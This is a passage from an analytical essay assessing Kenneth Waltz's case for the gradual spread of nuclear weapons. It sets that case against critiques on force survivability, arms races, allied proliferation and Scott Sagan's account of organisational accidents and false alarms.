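How much this damages Waltz's case depends on how desperate the attacker is. In the earlier example of an attacker with 1 to gain and 1,000 to lose, attacking was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below about one in a thousand. Even with a 0.99 chance of destroying each weapon, the chance that at least one of the ten survives is nearly 10 per cent, about a hundred times too high. To reduce it to one in a thousand, the attacker would need a 0.9999 chance of destroying each. Accuracy also doesn't help against a bomb the attacker has not found. If the attacker thinks there is one chance in twenty that an eleventh bomb exists, that alone should deter it.

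The result is different for a government that expects disaster if it waits. An attacker that would lose 500 even by staying at peace should strike once the chance of retaliation falls below about one in two. If it has a 0.9 chance of destroying each weapon, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives, so it should hold back. If the chance is 0.99, it should attack. Better aim and sensors therefore give a calm government little extra reason to launch a preventive attack, but they could easily lead a frightened one to launch a pre-emptive attack.

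A state can make up for its enemy's accuracy by building more weapons. If it has a hundred weapons and an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each one, the attacker has about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, roughly the same as against ten weapons at 0.9 each. But a hundred survivable weapons are no longer the cheap, simple force Waltz had in mind. His ten dummies would help less than he implied, because they are useful mainly against an enemy that is short of warheads, and one with plenty can hit all twenty targets.

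The example also assumes that the attacker's success against each weapon is independent of its success against the others, which is unlikely. A cyber-attack on the state's command system might disable all ten weapons at once, and a single order to disperse might save them all.

Surviving weapons must still reach their targets. Waltz conceded that a breakthrough in missile defence would upset his argument, but recent work suggests that small nuclear states can cope with the defences now in prospect. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) finds that any country, such as North Korea, that can build a long-range missile and a warhead small enough for it could also build decoys and other effective countermeasures. Large nuclear states look even safer. According to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), experts do not expect Russia to lose its ability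 to retaliate any time soon, even though the United States has been expanding its missile defences.

The Burevestnik also shows how making weapons safer from attack can make a crisis more dangerous. The missile could stay in the air so long that Russia could launch it at the first warning of trouble, before an enemy could destroy it on the ground, but the enemy might take the launch as preparation for an attack. New nuclear states next to their enemies would have even less time to think. Toby Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, expects them to feel strong pressure to use their weapons early, and perhaps to give local commanders, before a crisis begins, the authority to launch. A state in that position does not meet Waltz's requirement that it be able to wait.

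Greater accuracy also lets conventional weapons destroy some nuclear ones. In *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?*, Desmaele and Cooper (2026) consider conventional counterforce as a means of deterrence in Europe. Waltz thought leaders would be reluctant to launch a disarming strike partly because their own people and later generations would condemn them. That reluctance is presumably weaker if the strike uses only conventional weapons.

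Specialists disagree about how far this trend will go. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a model research proposal, describes one camp that thinks technology inevitably favours the attacker and another that thinks sensible investment can keep even small arsenals survivable. Either way, few countries have the satellites, submarines and accurate missiles needed for a disarming strike. Waltz's confidence is therefore more reasonable for two weak states facing each other than for a weak state facing the United States or China.

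### Bitter neighbours and reckless rulers

Many people worry less about the size of new nuclear forces than about who will own them. They fear, for example, that bitter enemies with a common border will be unable to resist using the weapons. Waltz answered that China and the Soviet Union had been such enemies, and that hatred seldom makes nations willing to run great risks. Arabs and Israelis had limited their wars despite their bitterness. He wrote that "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," and a few warheads could have devastated Egypt or Syria. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three.

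People most often named Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya as rulers too irrational for nuclear weapons. Waltz pointed out that Amin stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed British troops might come. When Egypt and Libya raided each other in July 1977, Qaddafi kept the fighting limited and accepted mediation. Waltz took these examples partly from Shai Feldman, who thought Arab leaders were as "sensitive to costs" as other rulers.

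Amin is a poor example, however. In 1978 his army invaded Tanzania, and the Tanzanians drove him from power the following spring, two years before Waltz's paper appeared, even though Qaddafi sent troops to help him. Waltz could answer that Tanzania had no nuclear weapons, and that Amin would have seen the danger if it had. But Waltz used the example to show that such rulers notice danger in time, and Amin did not.

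Others feared that revolutionary governments would use nuclear weapons to spread their revolutions. Waltz thought competition with other states would tame them, as it had tamed the Soviet Union and China. He also thought having nuclear weapons would make a weak state more exposed to attack. If somebody set off a bomb anonymously, the victim might blame a nuclear-armed Libya and strike it, so Libya would have to be careful even about what it said.

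Waltz thought few unstable governments would ever start a nuclear programme. Building a bomb takes years of steady administration, and rulers who may soon lose power have more urgent concerns. Soldiers who want political power are more interested in troops than in warheads, which are no use in a coup. He allowed that a programme begun in calm times might produce weapons in turbulent ones, but he couldn't see why anybody would use them in a struggle for power at home. Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired nuclear weapons. It is mildly encouraging that Pakistan has had a military coup since its nuclear tests without anyone using the weapons.

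Waltz's argument is harder to make for regions with several nuclear states. He thought multipolar systems were more dangerous than bipolar ones, but he also argued that additional nuclear states strengthen deterrence, because the Soviet Union had to worry about Britain, France and China as well as the United States. The two views are compatible if every nuclear force is secure from attack. But a state with ten bombs may face several enemies who could attack together, and its force might survive an attack by one of them but not by all. Dalton expects North Korea to worry about this if South Korea or Japan acquires nuclear weapons.

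Waltz even saw weakness as an advantage, because a small state that could lose everything in a few days of conventional war can easily convince others that it would use its nuclear weapons to save itself. It also has no allies to protect, so it avoids the American problem of convincing others that it would keep its promises to defend them. This is a good argument about credibility, but it also means that a small state may have to decide on nuclear war within days of a conventional defeat.

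Waltz accused Western writers of treating the people of poorer countries as "lesser breeds without the law", a phrase from Kipling. The accusation had some merit, since people had wrongly made similar predictions about a nuclear China in the 1960s. But it doesn't address the worry about vulnerable forces, which applies to any country with a small arsenal and a powerful enemy, however sensible its rulers.

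### Would new nuclear states race?

Waltz expected nuclear weapons to slow arms races. A force meant for winning a war has to keep up with the enemy's, he argued, but extra warheads add nothing to a secure deterrent: "More is not better if less is enough." Britain, France and China had all kept fairly modest forces, and he expected most future nuclear states to be too poor to buy more than they needed. He hoped these states would also save money on conventional arms. He thought nuclear weapons gave Pakistan an alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India.

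The United States and the Soviet Union had built much larger forces. Perry World House's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* puts the American arsenal's peak at around 30,000 warheads, in 1966, and the Soviet peak at around 40,000, in 1986. Waltz blamed their strategies. Both countries planned to fight a nuclear war as well as deter one, and both had far more warheads than there were cities worth striking. Their planners aimed the rest at the other side's weapons, which gave each side a reason to build more. Waltz also allowed for "human error and folly".

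In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press suggest instead that the vulnerability of arsenals helps to explain why states kept competing for security in the nuclear age. An arms race makes sense if a government suspects that its rival may one day be able to disarm it, or hopes to be able to disarm its rival. Lieber and Press later expanded the article into *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, which criticizes the theory that nuclear weapons have transformed international politics.

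This cannot be the whole explanation. In an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber and Press accept that nuclear stalemate was real in the later decades of the Cold War, yet the Soviet arsenal kept growing for most of that time. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that American leaders kept competing in this period partly because they believed technology could still upset the balance, and partly because competing well brought peacetime benefits, such as more confident allies. A state may therefore want more warheads than deterrence requires even if it never expects to use them.

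All of these explanations weaken Waltz's forecast. If the superpowers raced out of folly, new nuclear states may be foolish too. If they raced because their forces were or might become vulnerable, small states have more reason to race. And if they raced for political advantage, a secure deterrent would not have stopped them. Waltz's main remaining argument is that new nuclear states will be poor, which doesn't apply to those that are or become rich.

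China used to be Waltz's best example of a country relying on a small nuclear force. Montgomery and Yoshihara's *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (2026) reports that China tripled its arsenal from about 200 warheads to about 600 between 2020 and 2025, and that the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. It quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver, who says no nation has ever relied on minimum deterrence "for very long". That is an exaggeration, since China kept a small force for around half a century after its first test in 1964. But China expanded its force after it had become rich and its main rival had improved its missile defences and its ability to find and hit missiles, as Lieber and Press would expect.

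Nuclear weapons also haven't reduced spending on other arms much. Dalton observes that most nuclear states have also built up conventional forces, because nuclear threats do little to stop small attacks. Pakistan has kept a large army, though Waltz hoped it would escape its conventional arms race.

A new nuclear force can also affect arms races elsewhere. Waltz acknowledged that the Soviet Union justified some of its missiles by pointing to China, that these missiles alarmed Western Europe, and that NATO then planned new missiles, which alarmed the Soviet Union. He still thought great powers build arms mainly in response to one another. The same chain of reactions could happen again. Timothée Albessard (2026) warns that an American build-up for counterforce would make arms races and crises with China and Russia more dangerous.

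### How far Waltz's conclusion goes

Waltz favored the gradual spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that it is "better than no spread and better than rapid spread", and in the last sentence of his paper he called their measured spread "more to be welcomed than feared".

Waltz gave the American government more cautious advice. He thought it was wrong to oppose all spread, but that promoting spread would "replace one extreme policy with another". The United States should judge each case separately, sometimes pressing a country to stop and sometimes quietly accepting its weapons. The strongest way to persuade a country to do without nuclear weapons is to guarantee its security, preferably with American troops stationed there. Waltz asked how many countries Americans wanted to garrison, and thought that if they would not protect a country such as Pakistan, they should let it decide for itself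 whether to have nuclear weapons.

Waltz thought nuclear weapons should spread slowly because rapid change can be destabilising, and because states need time to learn to live with the weapons and understand the limits they impose. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected there would someday be "ten or twelve or eighteen". There are now nine. The weapons have spread slowly enough to satisfy him, so nobody knows what a rapid spread would do.

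Matthew Woods (2002) argues in *Reflections on nuclear optimism* that such reservations show that optimists like Waltz and the French strategist Pierre Gallois rely on a pessimistic view of human nature, which Waltz's theory was supposed to do without. Gallois had argued in the 1950s and early 1960s that more nuclear states would mean more peace, but he wanted the Americans to keep a check on the weapons and thought that only enlightened states would learn the right lessons. Woods goes too far in Waltz's case, since one can think that people need time to learn without thinking them wicked or irredeemably flawed. But he has found a real tension, because states would not need years of practice if their situation were enough to make them careful.

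A better reason for nuclear weapons to spread slowly is that a new force is most vulnerable when it is small. If several rivals acquired their first bombs at about the same time, each might have a chance to disarm another and reason to fear being disarmed. Gradual spread reduces the number of such moments.

Waltz did not expect American leniency to lead many more countries to build nuclear weapons. The United States had helped Britain with its nuclear force, continued aiding Israel after learning of its weapons, and kept supplying nuclear fuel to India after India's nuclear test. Few countries had followed their example, though by one estimate more than forty were able to make nuclear weapons. He concluded that most countries had their own reasons to hesitate. Dalton credits American policy much more, because it combined alliances with threats to withdraw protection. He lists West Germany,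 Italy, Australia, South Korea and Japan among the allies whose nuclear ambitions the United States contained. Waltz's explanation fits countries that felt safe, but the countries now reconsidering are those that felt threatened and had American protection, which Dalton's explanation fits better.

### Should America's allies have nuclear weapons?

Donald Trump revived the idea that the United States might accept nuclear weapons in friendly countries. Chevreuil (2026) recalls that Trump, as a candidate in 2016, described Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons as inevitable and potentially beneficial, although he also worried about proliferation. Dalton finds at least some public debate in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine about acquiring nuclear weapons. People in these countries are asking an old question, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Don't Let American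 Allies Go Nuclear* phrases as whether America would really risk Boston to protect Berlin.

In *America's Allies Should Go Nuclear*, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond (2025) propose that the United States encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons. A German force would let Europe defend itself and American troops go home. China might doubt that the United States would fight a nuclear war over East Asia, but it would find it harder to doubt that Japan would, because Japan is in the region. The three countries would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty through the treaty's withdrawal procedure, and the United States would give them diplomatic cover and advice on controlling the weapons.

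Graefrath and Raymond conclude that more nuclear weapons "might indeed be better", echoing the title of Waltz's paper, but their reasoning differs from his. They choose Canada, Germany and Japan for their stable governments, professional armed forces and commitment to international rules, whereas Waltz thought nuclear weapons would make almost any government careful. They borrow his argument when it suits them, remarking that if North Korea's Kim Jong Un can be prudent with his arsenal, leaders in Ottawa, Berlin and Tokyo can be too. But if the weapons have made even Kim prudent, good character is a weak reason for limiting them to three friendly countries, and Kim's prudence may not last if character does matter.

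Most of the replies concern the years before a new force is ready. Albessard (2025), in *The Perils of "Selective Proliferation" for U.S. Allies and the Global Order*, points out that making weapons-grade material, designing warheads small enough for missiles, testing them and building secure bases would take months or, more plausibly, years. Japan would also need satellites and other means of finding targets, and if it borrowed American ones it would lose much of the independence it wanted. While Japan was building the force, its enemies might attack the programme, and the United States would have less reason to protect it. Japanese officials studied the question in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and each time concluded that nuclear weapons would probably make the country less safe.

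A country would still be in danger after building its first bomb. Montgomery and Yoshihara describe a "valley of vulnerability", in which a new nuclear state has some weapons but its rivals have many more. China has missiles that can reach all of Japan and could attempt a disarming attack if it knew where Japan's weapons were. Dalton thinks the risk of attack would fade only when a country had perhaps 100 or more survivable weapons. Waltz would call that number far too high, and he would probably be right for most enemies. But the survival calculation gives Dalton some support if the enemy has hundreds of warheads, accurate missiles and good satellites.

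The United States could supply an ally with technology and promise to defend it while it builds a nuclear force. Montgomery and Yoshihara call this "managed proliferation", and object that it would increase the burden that nuclear-armed allies were supposed to relieve. Waltz thought great powers would be unlikely to give much help, and that new nuclear states would manage without it. In Japan's case this looks complacent, since its most likely enemy is much stronger than it is.

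Critics also doubt that Washington could stop at three countries. Graefrath and Raymond think South Korea would have less reason to follow Japan because it has American protection. Albessard finds this unconvincing, and it is an odd reason to give when their argument begins from doubts about American protection. Rivals might also arm their own allies. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) argues that Graefrath and Raymond underestimate this risk, and Dalton notes that Russia has already stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus.

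Waltz has a better answer to the fear that nuclear weapons would break up America's alliances. NATO survived when Britain and France acquired them, because both countries still needed American help with everything else. Dalton replies that neither country was on the front line and that both got the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He warns that a nuclear Japan might start a crisis with China and expect American support, or that Americans might decide an ally with its own bomb could look after itself. He adds that nuclear weapons tend to outlast friendly relations between countries. The United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

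The two sides also disagree about cost. Graefrath and Raymond think a nuclear force would be a useful way for Germany and Canada to meet NATO's target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in January 2026 that Europeans would need to spend 10 per cent to defend themselves without the United States, including billions of euros on nuclear weapons. Rutte has an obvious interest in keeping the alliance together, but his figure at least includes the conventional forces that nuclear states have continued to need.

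The critics make a strong case that getting nuclear weapons would be dangerous for Japan. They say less about whether Japan would be safer once it had a secure force, for example on submarines. Montgomery and Yoshihara answer that China could still use economic pressure and small military provocations, but Waltz never claimed that nuclear weapons prevent those. They would prefer that the United States go on protecting its allies, but the allies doubt that it will. Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press (2026), in *The Broken Nuclear Umbrella*, warn that unless the United States reforms its system of guarantees, vulnerable allies may rush to build their own arsenals, with dangerous consequences. Waltz opposed such rapid spread, and these countries' first weapons would be within reach of Chinese or Russian missiles.

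## Accidents, false alarms and military control

Waltz trusted new nuclear states to keep their weapons secure because they would want to. Scott Sagan, who debated him in a book they published in 1995 and revised in 2003 and 2012, agreed that governments want secure weapons but doubted that they would achieve this, because large organisations, rather than presidents and prime ministers, guard the warheads and watch the radar screens. According to an abstract on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Arms Control* page, Sagan's argument does not depend on leaders being irrational.

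In *More Will Be Worse*, his half of the debate, Sagan drew on studies of how large organisations behave. Their members cannot think through every decision from scratch, so they follow routines, notice mainly what their training has prepared them to notice, and settle for the first answer that seems good enough. Different parts of an organisation also have conflicting goals, as sales and production departments do in a firm. In the armed forces, each service and command wants money and independence for itself. As a result, a country can end up with forces that no sensible government would have chosen, even when everyone involved does a reasonable job by their own standards.

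### Officers and civilians

Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States, where officers were highly professional and civilians were firmly in charge. He reasoned that any problem found there would probably be worse elsewhere.

Waltz had suggested in 1981 that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians. Sagan found that senior officers were the most persistent advocates of preventive war inside the American government in the early Cold War. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the air force, warned that the country was heading for a time when its survival would depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". In mid-1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on the case for deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America.

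Eisenhower asked a group of officers that June, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He pictured starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan thinks officers tend to neglect this question because they are trained to defeat the enemy and regard the postwar world as the politicians' job. They would also rather attack according to their own plan than wait for someone else's.

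As Sagan acknowledges, none of this shows that the United States nearly started a preventive war. The civilians prevailed each time. When China entered the Korean War in November 1950, Truman's generals and civilian advisers all advised against using the atomic bomb in Korea. But Waltz had written that a country does not need civilian control to avoid a highly destructive war, and the civilians' objections to preventive war seem to have mattered. Where officers govern, there may be nobody to ask Eisenhower's question. Sagan worried most about Pakistan, where the army had ruled for more than half the country's history.

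The armed services also did not always prioritize protecting nuclear weapons from attack. In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases that were highly vulnerable to a Soviet attack. Air force rules required the facilities on each base to be close together to save money on pipelines and roads. SAC changed its plans only after civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, appealed to its superiors. The navy's leaders did not want missile submarines, which later became the safest part of the American nuclear force. They feared the submarines would take money from other navy programs, and many submariners thought submarines were for sinking ships.

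The Soviet navy revealed its submarines' patrol plans through carelessness on shore. It sent messages to its missile submarine base at Petropavlovsk through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and left many of them unencrypted because it thought those waters were safe from spies. It also put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. The Americans found the cable, tapped it and learned when and where the submarines would patrol.

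China took even longer than the superpowers to protect its weapons. It tested a bomb in 1964 but, according to Sagan, had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s, even though the Soviet Union had threatened it with nuclear attack in 1969. The officers in charge of its missiles kept asking for more missiles and did little to hide those they had. This counts against Waltz's view that secure forces were easy to build. The Soviet Union still refrained from attacking, however.

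### How a back-up can cause an accident

Sagan's argument about accidents starts from *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied nuclear power stations, chemical plants and oil tankers. Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex in his sense if its parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to catch a mistake. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, since an error in the timetable can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A nuclear warning system has both features, and its operators may have only minutes to catch a mistake because the weapons have to be ready to fire before an attack destroys them.

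Engineers usually guard against failure by adding back-ups. If an alarm misses an attack one time in a hundred, and a second, independent alarm does the same, both will miss it only one time in ten thousand. But if either alarm alone can set off a response, the second one also roughly doubles the number of false warnings. A back-up can also fail for the same reason as the original, or cause a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

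Sagan's best example comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States built a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with Thule, they would not know whether a line had failed or an attack had begun, so they installed sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own check and kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to a force that was always ready for war.

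Nobody at headquarters seems to have considered what would happen if the bomber crashed on the base and one of its bombs exploded. The radar link would go dead, the sensors would indicate a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would not answer. All three checks would point to a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash, on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials then ended the routine flights of armed bombers. SAC kept planning to fly them over Thule in future crises.

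Organisations can learn from accidents, but Sagan thinks blame makes this harder. Senior people benefit from blaming the operator, since firing somebody is cheaper than redesigning a system and spares them from criticism. Operators know this, so they have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

### October 1962

In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Bernstein writes that the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons during the crisis and the Soviet Union about 3,000. Bernstein thinks the crisis could easily have become an all-out nuclear exchange. Waltz had pointed to the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev, but Sagan looked at what their forces were doing during the crisis. Kennedy was often only dimly aware of events beyond the White House, according to a paper from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

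At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Soviet intelligence might have learned about the warheads and mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. Somebody altered the evidence when investigators came after the crisis.

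On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. This set off alarms at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, the alarm for war sounded by mistake and pilots ran to their aircraft. An official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Two days later an American U-2 spy plane, collecting samples from Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over Siberia. Nobody had thought to cancel such flights. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort it home, but the U-2 got away before the two groups of fighters met. On the same day American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his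 men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him down. The story is based on recollections from decades later, and others who were there have disputed parts of it.

On 28 October, operators at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Somebody at a radar station had put in a test tape simulating an attack just as a satellite came into view. The operators discovered the mistake only when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion.

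Even the leaders' careful decisions relied on poor information. The Soviet Union had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, intended for battlefield use, so an American invasion might have met nuclear weapons that Kennedy did not know were there. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how participants revealed the presence of these weapons at conferences that began in the late 1980s. Sagan adds that the commands involved in the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Tampa incidents did not change their procedures afterwards and repeated some of the same risky operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973.

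### Four later alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed data from an exercise into the live warning system, much the same error as the test tape of 1962. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him aboard. Within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The air force learned from the mistake only after repeating it, and later built a separate site for running tests.

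The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, about three weeks after one of its fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more, because its sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had passed on the warning as real, his superiors might have had the same doubts, but they would have had less time to consider them.

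In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks earlier, but the radar operators never received it. The next day, Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase lets the president authorise an attack. It had soon become clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how serious the incident was, and US-Russian relations were good enough that a surprise American attack would have seemed very strange.

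The last case involves two of the newer nuclear states. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged property near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. India gave no public explanation for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Restraint might have been harder during a crisis, or if the missile had hit a crowded building.

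### What a near miss can show

These incidents prove that such failures can happen. They also weaken the claim that fear of nuclear war is enough to make organisations careful, since some of them happened in October 1962, when that fear could hardly have been greater. They do not establish how close any of the incidents came to war.

We can't judge the danger from the number of false alarms alone, because we also need to know how likely each one was to lead to war. Suppose there have been ten serious false alarms. If each had one chance in a thousand of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 1 per cent, but if each had one chance in ten, it was about 65 per cent.

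Optimists can fairly say that some of the incidents show safeguards working. In 1979 the officers checked the warning against other sensors, as they were supposed to. Craig, in *Testing Organisation Man*, an article on Sagan's study of the crisis, gives more credit to individual common sense and "simple dumb luck", an explanation that fits the bear and U-2 incidents better. Petrov's case involves both a safeguard and luck, because a duty officer is there to use his judgement, but the Soviet Union had not deliberately put a sceptical one on duty that night.

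The record is also incomplete. Historians know most about American incidents because the United States has released the most documents, while China, Israel and Pakistan have released far less. Even in the United States, officers hid what they had done at Malmstrom. But people who tell these stories have an interest in making them exciting, and some of the best-known details rest on one person's memory.

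### Waltz's replies

In 1981 Waltz wrote that "we do not have to wonder" whether new nuclear states will look after their weapons, because they won't want to hit another country by accident and provoke retaliation. He kept this position through the later editions of the debate. He thought that most organisations can survive their accidents, but that people who handle nuclear weapons take care because they know how serious the consequences of a mistake could be.

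Sagan's evidence suggests that fear can raise the risk of an accident as well as lower it. The officers at Malmstrom were afraid of being unable to launch their missiles in time, so they removed a protection against launching them by mistake. Governments want weapons that always fire when ordered and never otherwise, but measures that serve the first aim often harm the second. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, by the blogger Milan, quotes Sagan's conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the American armed forces had managed this dilemma "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Sagan blamed the remaining dangers on the limits of any organisation, not on incompetence.

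Waltz's second reply, that a handful of bombs is easier to control than thousands, is better. Sagan partly agrees. He wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some new nuclear states, which kept few weapons, stored the warheads away from the missiles and left civilians in charge of them. A disassembled bomb cannot go off by accident, but a state that fears a sudden attack will want to assemble its weapons and spread them out. It then loses much of this safety just when a false alarm is most likely.

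Sagan also thinks new nuclear states have problems that their small size does not solve. Their bombs may be crude. United Nations inspectors who studied Iraq's design after the 1991 Gulf War found it so unstable that one of them said he would not want to be nearby if it "fell off the edge of this desk". States with secret programmes cannot easily test their weapons, and outsiders cannot check whether the weapons are safe. Missiles fired between neighbours would arrive sooner than American or Soviet missiles did in the 1960s, which took about half an hour, so there would be less time to look for a mistake.

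A government that fears losing its leaders in the first strike may also let local commanders fire. Saddam Hussein did this in 1990–91 with missiles carrying chemical and biological weapons. He told their commanders to launch them at Israel if they believed Baghdad had come under nuclear attack, and they could treat a loss of all contact with the capital as evidence. On 28 January 1991 American bombs blew up an ammunition store near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. If a similar explosion near Baghdad had cut the telephone lines, Iraqi officers might have believed the capital was under nuclear attack.

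Sagan argued that political turmoil can also lead to nuclear accidents, even if rivals for power have no use for the weapons. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. He knew the risk but wanted a dramatic success to protect the weapons programme from radicals. The test worked, but his decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear makes people careful.

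In the 2003 edition Sagan added terrorism, arguing that terrorists might get weapons from unstable states and could use them without fear of retaliation. He raised this again in 2010 in *Sagan Responds*, and also pointed to the many close calls of the Cold War. In *Waltz Responds*, published alongside it, Waltz called terrorists "a big annoyance" who could not destroy a society or hold territory. This is true of the terrorists of 2001, but it is a weak answer to the concern about terrorists with a nuclear bomb. Waltz did not address the close calls.

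His third reply was that no accident had led to nuclear war. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, reports that several studies of later nuclear rivalries found that events fitted Waltz's theory better than Sagan's. But a theory that fits events better may still be a bad guide to policy. Knopf quotes Peter Feaver as saying that a theory which correctly predicted peace 99.5 per cent of the time would belong in the social science hall of fame, but would still leave out the cases that matter most. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, called the debate a completely unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time.

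If Sagan predicts an accident without saying when, no number of years without one can prove him wrong. Knopf more usefully suggests treating Sagan's theory as an explanation of the exceptions to Waltz's. On this view, most nuclear states behave sensibly most of the time, and organisational failures account for the rest. The question is then how common the exceptions are.

The reviewer in The National Interest complains that Sagan concedes too much, because he seems to have no objection to nuclear spread if states manage their weapons properly. Sagan would answer that many of them won't. He also doubts that outside help would solve the problem, because new nuclear states would be reluctant to reveal their weak points to American advisers, and safer bombs might encourage them to keep more weapons on alert.

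### Nine nuclear states or eighteen

Some arithmetic shows what the number of nuclear states might add. Call it a grave accident if a nuclear weapon explodes by mistake or somebody launches one without authority. Suppose each nuclear state has a 0.1 per cent chance of a grave accident each year, independently of the others. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. With n states, the chance of at least one grave accident in 50 years is

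1 − 0.999^(50n).

The chance of a grave accident comes to about 36 per cent for the present nine nuclear states and about 59 per cent for eighteen, the largest number Waltz mentioned in 1981. These are not the chances of a nuclear war, because a grave accident might not lead to one.

Waltz's observation that no grave accident has happened is compatible with both a very safe future and a very dangerous one, so it does little to settle whether 0.1 per cent is too high. Nuclear states have had weapons for roughly 500 years in total, counting from each country's first. If each state's annual risk were 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through those years without a grave accident would be 61 per cent. At 0.6 per cent the chance would fall to about 5 per cent, so risks much higher than that are hard to believe. But at 0.6 per cent, nine states would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one grave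 accident in the next 50 years.

The assumption that every state runs the same risk is certainly wrong. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux 2021) attributes differences in how India, Pakistan and Britain control their weapons to whether a state has a stronger enemy nearby, how seriously its rulers are threatened at home, and how independent its armed forces are. By these measures Pakistan looks much riskier than Britain. If nine new nuclear states each had a risk of 0.3 per cent a year, while the present nine stayed at 0.1, the chance of a grave accident in 50 years would be 84 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if all eighteen were at 0.1. If Waltz is right about small arsenals and the newcomers' risk is only 0.01 per cent a year, the chance would be 39 per cent, hardly more than with the present nine alone. Most of the disagreement about numbers is therefore about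 which countries would get nuclear weapons next and how they would handle them.

The risks are also not independent. A false alarm is most dangerous when there is an enemy to suspect, and doubling the number of nuclear states from nine to eighteen would raise the number of possible pairs from 36 to 153. Most of these pairs would not be enemies (Britain and France are not), but a few new rivalries could matter more than the total number of pairs. A crisis may also put several countries on alert at once, so that accidents come in clusters. For a given average risk, clustering makes an accident-free period more likely, but it also makes it more likely that one accident will set off another.

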